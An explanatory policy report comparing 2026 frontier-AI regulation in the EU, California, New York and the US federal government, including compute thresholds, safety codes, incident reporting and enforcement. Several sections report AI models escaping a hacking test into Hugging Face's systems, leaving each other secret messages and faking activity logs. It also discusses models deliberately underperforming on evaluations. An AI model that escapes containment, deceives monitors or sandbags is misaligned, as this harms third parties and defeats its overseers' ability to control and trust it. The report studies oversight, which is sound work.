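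The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes a more specific criticism in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She praises the nudifier ban as a real solution to a demonstrable problem, but argues that the delay does not fix the Act's design faults. The standards are supposed to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so one that suits hospitals may be nearly meaningless for schools. There are also too few notified bodies that can assess a product under several laws at once. A provider that had no standard to follow in 2026 may therefore still be waiting for one in December 2027, which is a serious possibility given that only one had been published by October 2026.

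EDRi and its allies had different objections to the delay. They accept that the standards were late, but think the Commission should have responded with guidance, money and faster work on the standards instead of reopening the law. They also complain that it changed a major law without a proper impact assessment. In their view, the delay postpones both safeguards and accountability while employers, schools and police forces keep using the systems.

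In the recruitment example, if the company fixes its software only when the Act forces it to, women lose 12,000 places on shortlists because of the 16-month delay. The real loss would be smaller if some companies made such fixes anyway or were caught under existing discrimination law, though the Commission considers existing law insufficient for AI.

For some systems the delay could last much longer than 16 months. The European Union's legislators confirmed that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements unless the design changes significantly. A company could launch its recruitment software in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years. If it later found the penalty for parental leave, redesigning the software to remove it might count as a significant change and trigger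 all the duties at once, which gives the company a reason to leave the fault alone. This exemption seems harder to defend than the delay itself, since the current lack of standards does not justify exempting old products once standards exist.

EDRi's other main worry is that the postponement sets a precedent. If lawmakers can reopen a law before it applies, companies that dislike it have a reason to lobby instead of preparing, and another missed deadline for the standards would strengthen their case for a second postponement. The EU could have avoided the need for new legislation with each delay by making the duties start a set period after the standards were published, similar to the automatically adjusting rules that Bennear and Wiener describe. But companies help write those standards, so they could then postpone the duties by working slowly.

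## The EU's rules for the most capable models

The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses but not its rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, when its AI Office gained the power to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and impose fines. The strictest duties cover models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

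### Which models count

A model belongs in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure directly, so Article 51 presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP).

Developers can estimate a model's training compute with a common rule of thumb, which multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it takes about 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, so the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

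The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, its test results and how many people and businesses use it.

Training compute is a convenient proxy because a developer knows it before anyone tests the model, and it does not depend on the testers' skill. It also worked well at first. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the threshold captured every frontier model of July 2025.

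Training compute becomes a weaker proxy for capability as algorithms improve. Suppose, for illustration, that developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability. A model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would take 10^25 in August 2025 and 3.3 × 10^24 in August 2026. By then the presumption would no longer apply, though the model would be just as dangerous. DeepSeek's published figures suggest this has already happened. The base of its leading model used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

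The threshold can also catch too many models, since developers keep using more compute for training and a model far from the frontier can pass 10^25 FLOP. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Their statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the code, *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. The chairs want the Commission to update the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based on capabilities.

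Raising the compute threshold would exclude the unremarkable models but would also miss more of the capable models trained with less compute. The Commission can designate those, provided it notices them in time. A capability threshold would fit the purpose better, but someone would have to test every plausible model against it, and the compute threshold exists partly to avoid that work.

### From the Act to the Code of Practice

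Article 53 covers all general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from attack.

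Article 55 is less than a page long and does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and civil society. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as voluntary but adequate, meaning that a company can show it complies with the Act by following the code. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance by other means.

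The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It follows the usual risk management cycle and looks much like the companies' own safety frameworks. The example here is an imaginary developer, with invented figures, whose next model is very good at breaking into computer networks.

The company first writes a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It must finalize this document at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework specifies when the company will run quick tests during development and which safeguards it will need as the model becomes more capable. The company must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of danger. The company in our example forecasts a model capable of breaking into well-defended networks between March and September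 2027. Regulators seldom get such forecasts, and the AI Office could use this one to plan when to have its own testers ready.

Next, the company identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The compulsory list includes some risks that are missing from the voluntary frameworks, such as hacking, which Anthropic's leaves out, and manipulation, which OpenAI's leaves out.

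The company then analyzes each risk by gathering outside evidence, testing the model, working out how an attack might unfold and estimating the probability and severity of harm. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the criminals they are worried about, and must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already assessed as safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

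These requirements are demanding, but the resulting estimate can be very vague. The Code accepts a probability distribution or a range of damage in euros, but also a single word such as "moderate". An official can't easily tell whether one company's "moderate" is higher than another's.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The company must decide whether the risks are acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it divides the model's possible capabilities into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It explains which tiers are acceptable and with which safeguards, and it adds a safety margin for uncertainty. The company has to choose the tiers and the size of the margin itself, because neither the Act nor the Code sets them.

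Suppose our company's unacceptable tier starts at a 50% success rate in breaking into a simulated network with active defenders. The model succeeds in 32 of 100 attempts. After earlier models were released, outsiders built better tools that raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points, so the company adds 10 points as a margin. The adjusted rate is 42%, which is below 50%, so the release can go ahead.

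A rival that set its limit at 40% would have to hold back the same model. So would our company if its margin also covered the uncertainty from running only 100 attempts. The model's true success rate could be as high as about 42%, and adding the 10 points for better tools gives 52%, which is above the 50% limit. The Code requires the margin to take account of the tests' limitations, so the AI Office could reasonably object to the smaller margin. But it would find it much harder to prove that 50% is the wrong limit.

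The rules are clearer about what follows an unacceptable result. The company must stop developing, selling or using the model until it has made the risk acceptable. It may have to restrict access, add safeguards or recall the model, and then assess the risks again. These requirements are firmer than the voluntary frameworks' promises to consider a pause. The measurable tiers also address part of SaferAI's complaint about undefined terms.

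The Code's preamble recognizes the precautionary principle, especially where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. In keeping with this principle, developers must justify a model's release in advance, but they only have to meet their own standard, so the precaution is mild.

### Safeguards, model reports and incidents

Safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Our company might filter requests, train the model to refuse some of them, or release it first to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. It must also protect the model from theft. At a minimum, it should be able to resist insiders, including AI models, and a group equivalent to ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It can skip this protection if anyone can already download a more capable model. Like the clauses about rivals in the companies'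 own frameworks, this exemption makes the level of security depend on what the least cautious developer does.

Before release, the company writes a model report for the AI Office. The report explains why the risks are acceptable, what could invalidate that conclusion and how the company decided to proceed. It includes the test results and any available reports from outside evaluators. For its most capable models, the company normally has to update the report at least every six months.

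The AI Office does not approve the report and may not receive it until the day of release. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim version and wait up to 15 more business days for the rest. Officials may therefore start reading the evidence after customers have begun using the model.

If something goes wrong, the deadline for the first incident report depends on the type of harm.

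| What the model directly or indirectly caused | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The company then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

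Under these deadlines, a company with five days to report an incident to regulators can publish a blog post about it on the first day. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news article (高, 2026), reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI intrusion at Hugging Face from a company blog post.

### Who signed and who refused

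The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said at the time that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and that the copyright rules went too far.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about it going beyond the Act, since Article 55 does not mention tiers, safety margins or 20-day evaluations. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because without the Code a developer has only the general wording of Article 55 to follow and has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. Refusing does keep Meta free to argue for different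 methods. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, are not on the list of signatories either.

Most of the leading Western developers accepted the safety chapter, at least formally. They were already taking many of the measures it contains. When the Code came out, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested that it might shape expectations for frontier AI well beyond Europe.

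### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The Commission has escalating powers to request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), and require a company to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Refusing an information request can by itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

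Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance with the rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining its powers. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. He says the requests show that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

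Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

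The Commission sharpened its public tone in September, after more news about OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told companies to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

By October 9 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's intrusions, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report.

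In November the Commission asked both companies for more details. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently not fined any company or ordered one to change or withdraw a model. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the law encourages it to start by requesting information. The Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has gathered is insufficient, though it may also evaluate one to investigate a systemic risk.

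### Do the rules cover a model that escapes from a test?

The intrusions are an awkward first case because they happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree.

The main argument against coverage is that Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A developer could say that an internal hacking test of an unreleased model is exactly what this exclusion was written for. The Commission could reply that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the test met this description once the models entered Hugging Face's systems. It could also cite the Code, in which signatories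 such as OpenAI and Anthropic recognize that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, though a voluntary code can't extend the scope of a law.

The Commission's position seems stronger where the model was already on sale. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face. A company that sells a model in the EU has to manage the model's systemic risks, and an unplanned attack on another company is good evidence about those risks, wherever the attack began.

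If the exclusion does cover tests of unreleased models, the Act has a serious gap. During the months of testing before a release, the AI Office would have to rely largely on what developers choose to disclose.

### Self-declaration and verification

In November three organizations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about compute use and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with its full range of escalating powers, up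 to fines and removal from the market.

The Commission can now check developers' safety claims by demanding documents, gaining access to a model and running its own tests. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. A developer that exaggerates its safety now risks an inspection, a fine or exposure by an employee with evidence. Under the voluntary frameworks, outsiders had no right to see anything the company had not published.

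The reply is stronger for some claims than others. Test results are fairly easy to check if the AI Office has access to the model and competent staff. The model report must also include at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show how a test works but can easily miss an occasional problem. If the model deliberately underperformed in 5 of 100 attempts, five random samples would include at least one of those attempts only about 23% of the time.

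Compute is harder to check. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP falls outside Article 55 unless the Commission designates its model. The AI Office can demand the training records, but it needs a reason to suspect the number is wrong. An employee might provide that reason, so the whistleblower channel could be valuable.

Verification also requires staff, and Stan reports that the evaluation unit had 36 when the powers took effect. In 2025 the drafters of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in total to implement the Act. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, because people who can test frontier models can usually earn far more at the companies that build them. If the duties apply to 10 companies, the unit has three or four people for each, which may be enough to read the reports carefully and repeat a few important tests. If 300 models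 exceed the compute threshold, each person has to cover more than eight. An outdated threshold would therefore weaken enforcement against the most dangerous models as well as burden the developers of ordinary ones.

The critics seem right that the regime still depends mainly on self-declaration, although it no longer has to, as the defenders say. The letter's proposal would help with false or careless claims, but it would not settle what level of risk is acceptable. If the AI Office repeated our imaginary company's test and got the same result, 32 successes in 100, it would have verified everything the company said, but the company would still have chosen the 50% limit itself.

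The Commission can challenge such a limit, but by then the burden of proof has largely moved from the developer, which had to justify releasing the model, to the Commission. Article 93 lets the Commission impose extra safeguards because of the danger itself only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. That could take months, given a small staff and immature tests.

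Common tiers would make the task easier, because an official could compare every model with the same limit. The safety chapter's drafters recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. By then the AI Office should have model reports showing the limit each company set, and could at least ask the most permissive companies why their limits are looser.

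## California and New York: disclosure laws for frontier developers

Under the EU's safety code, a developer that finds its model too dangerous must stop selling it. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar rule, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules and follow them. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and they cover nearly the same models, so they allow a fairly direct comparison between a precautionary law and a more innovation-led one.

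### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it from theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not have released it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

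The developer would have judged a model's risk without needing an official's approval, and the attorney general could have sued if that judgment looked wrong. This arrangement is much closer to the weak form of the precautionary principle than to the Wingspread statement, though the attorney general could have sued before anyone was harmed.

Eight of California's members of Congress argued to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom objected instead that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so "could give the public a false sense of security". Cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek's soon supported his point, but the law he signed a year later has the same compute threshold.

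### Who and what SB 53 covers

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". That threshold is ten times the EU's, which already seems too high to cover DeepSeek's leading model. The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which must also, together with its affiliates, have had "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the previous year.

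A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
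- evade the control of its developer or user

These conditions leave out some large harms. Suppose a criminal directs a model step by step in an attack on a hospital network, and 60 patients die. The attack might not count because a human supervised it. Ten thousand separate AI-run frauds of $200,000 each would not count either, although they add up to $2 billion.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 1, 2026) |
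|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Release | Developer may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer may release, but must publish a report on the model |
| Safety policy | Must reflect reasonable care | Must address ten topics, but the developer chooses the safeguards |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
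| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for repeat violations, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing to train a model, and its tests suggest that the model could help attackers black out a city. SB 1047 would have required the developer to withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. If the developer had released it anyway and created an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought a court order and a penalty of up to $20 million. Under SB 53, the developer may release the model if its own framework allows the release and it publishes a summary of its risk assessment.

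The penalty clause in SB 53 mentions only large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

### The case for disclosure

After the veto, an expert group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that developers should design the safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them because they hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies should then check the developers' claims. They present SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma, because it gathers evidence for later laws.

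Disclosure also makes enforcement easier. To win a case under SB 1047, the attorney general might have had to persuade a court that a model posed an unreasonable risk, which experts could dispute for years. Under SB 53, the attorney general only has to show that the company didn't do what it said it would. Before the law, a company risked little more than embarrassment if it ignored its voluntary framework.

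But the law gives developers a reason to make vague promises. If one developer promises 20 days of outside testing before each release, another promises "appropriate" testing, and both test for five days, only the first has clearly broken the law. A developer can also rewrite an inconvenient promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a literal reading, it could change the promise, release the model and explain the change four weeks later.

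The fines are also small for companies of this size. If a developer earns $10 billion a year and a new model would raise its revenue by 5%, delaying the model by a week costs about $10 million in revenue. Paying the maximum penalty for skipping a promised week-long test would be cheaper than delaying the release to run it. The law therefore depends heavily on companies' concern for their reputations, and on customers, investors and journalists reading what they publish.

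### OpenAI and its own framework

The first public accusation came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. OpenAI had rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against deceptive or sabotaging behavior, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". That ambiguity makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke a promise.

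The second accusation is stronger. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties. It sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to assign each new model a tier in every category. But the safety reports for its next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra, did not mention any tiers.

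OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, that would probably not be enough for the risks SB 53 covers, because the law requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model.

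The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier counts separately. Neither sum would be a large expense for OpenAI. But as supporters of disclosure had hoped, a small nonprofit with no access to the company found the gap by comparing two sets of public documents.

### The incident that nobody had to report

Incident reporting has worked less well. In the summer, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had no duty to tell the state, according to Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. He told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

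Under SB 53, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face intrusion met none of these criteria.

The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt. This provision comes closer to applying, because Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reads this as excluding OpenAI's test. That seems debatable, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which leaves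 a developer plenty of room to decide against reporting.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he is probably right. Its definition of an incident included models acting on their own and critical failures of technical controls if these demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. But the bill's ban on risky releases would not have prevented the intrusion, because it did not apply to models that a company was only training or evaluating. The duty to have security measures in place before training might have helped.

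California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he sued the company in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. Public nuisance is an old doctrine against conduct that harms the community, and California could have used it without SB 53. As of early December 2026, apparently no court had imposed a penalty under SB 53.

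### Trust without much verification

A year before, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement would depend on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The warning fairly describes enforcement in 2026. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, according to the California Assembly's analysis, but the final law does not.

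METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, but on OpenAI's terms. Mission Local reports that their inquiry covered 18 days starting in late June, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. An auditor with a legal right of access could have refused such limits.

The public can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025) and the state's first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that these could become a formality if nobody analyzes them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy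 committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that limited the new protection to staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer who happens to find a falsified test result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 1047 would have protected all employees, as well as contractors working on these risks.

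OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wants stronger security and mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, suggested that such rules could also protect OpenAI by raising smaller rivals' costs. The $500 million revenue threshold could exempt startups, which would make this objection less serious. The request also addresses the right problem, since the intrusion began in a test and a model's public report is not due until release.

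### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

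The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version adopts California's definitions and places extra duties on large developers. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, as in California.

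New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. That alert also describes fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but the firm's later alert, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, says the amended law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

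The more important difference may be the regulator. New York is creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which can write rules under the act. California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year but can only recommend that the legislature change them. If the compute threshold or the list of reportable incidents proves too narrow, California will need a new law to change it. New York may be able to clarify some requirements faster, though its regulator cannot change the statute.

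Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Can Washington override the states?

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order directs federal agencies to challenge such laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling, an agency with the legal authority to override the law, or an act of Congress. The Federal Communications Commission had already asked whether it could use its own powers to preempt state AI laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 23 other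 attorneys general objected, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

A year after the order, SB 53 was still in force, New York's law was weeks from taking effect, and Congress had apparently passed nothing to replace either. The federal government had since introduced a framework for frontier models, but it was voluntary and so did not displace state law.

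The best argument for overriding the states is that a frontier model is a single product for the whole country. A developer can't easily train one version for California and another for Texas, so it will follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Voters in one state then decide what everyone else can use. With 50 different laws, a company might also spend more on lawyers than on testing.

So far, though, the laws are similar. A developer that reports every qualifying incident within 72 hours will usually meet both states' deadlines. SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, once federal rules at least as strict exist.

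The best argument for keeping the state laws is that no binding federal law would replace them. Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority because of its record of gridlock on data protection and AI, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Striking down the state laws now would remove the duty to publish a framework and the penalty for breaking it. Concern about a patchwork of state laws is therefore a good reason to pass a national law, but it only weakly supports cancelling the state laws first.

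A national law could leave the public worse protected if it copied SB 53 and barred states from going further. California could then no longer widen SB 53's definition of an incident, which did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion.

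## The US federal government: from deregulation to approving releases

The Trump administration took office in January 2025 promising to remove the few federal AI rules that existed. It later began deciding when individual frontier models could go on sale, while opposing state AI laws as too burdensome. In June 2026 it forced two Anthropic models off the market, and in July it cleared an OpenAI model for general release.

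### From repeal to review

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and, as TechTarget recounts, signed a deregulatory order on "removing barriers" the same month. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to cut rules that slowed AI. It also asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

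Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability alarmed Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to an article in Just Security. Hours before a signing ceremony in May, Trump called off an order on early government access to models over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China. He signed a revised version on June 2. The Washington Times (2026) reports that both versions were voluntary, but the new one explicitly ruled out licensing.

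### Executive Order 14409

Much of the signed text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns defense against hackers. Section 2 creates a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools. These measures are sensible because fixing flaws was the bottleneck in Project Glasswing. Section 4 tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

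Section 3 deals with releases. Its first clause gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well models can hack, and to set the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The definition considers only hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

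The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret benchmarks with the EU's published criteria. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test and avoids revealing to attackers which abilities worry the government. But developers can't tell in advance whether their models qualify, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike.

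The second clause calls for a voluntary framework under which developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait more than 30 days. If a developer handed over a model on March 1, and a two-week partner preview followed the full government review, the public would get the model in mid-April.

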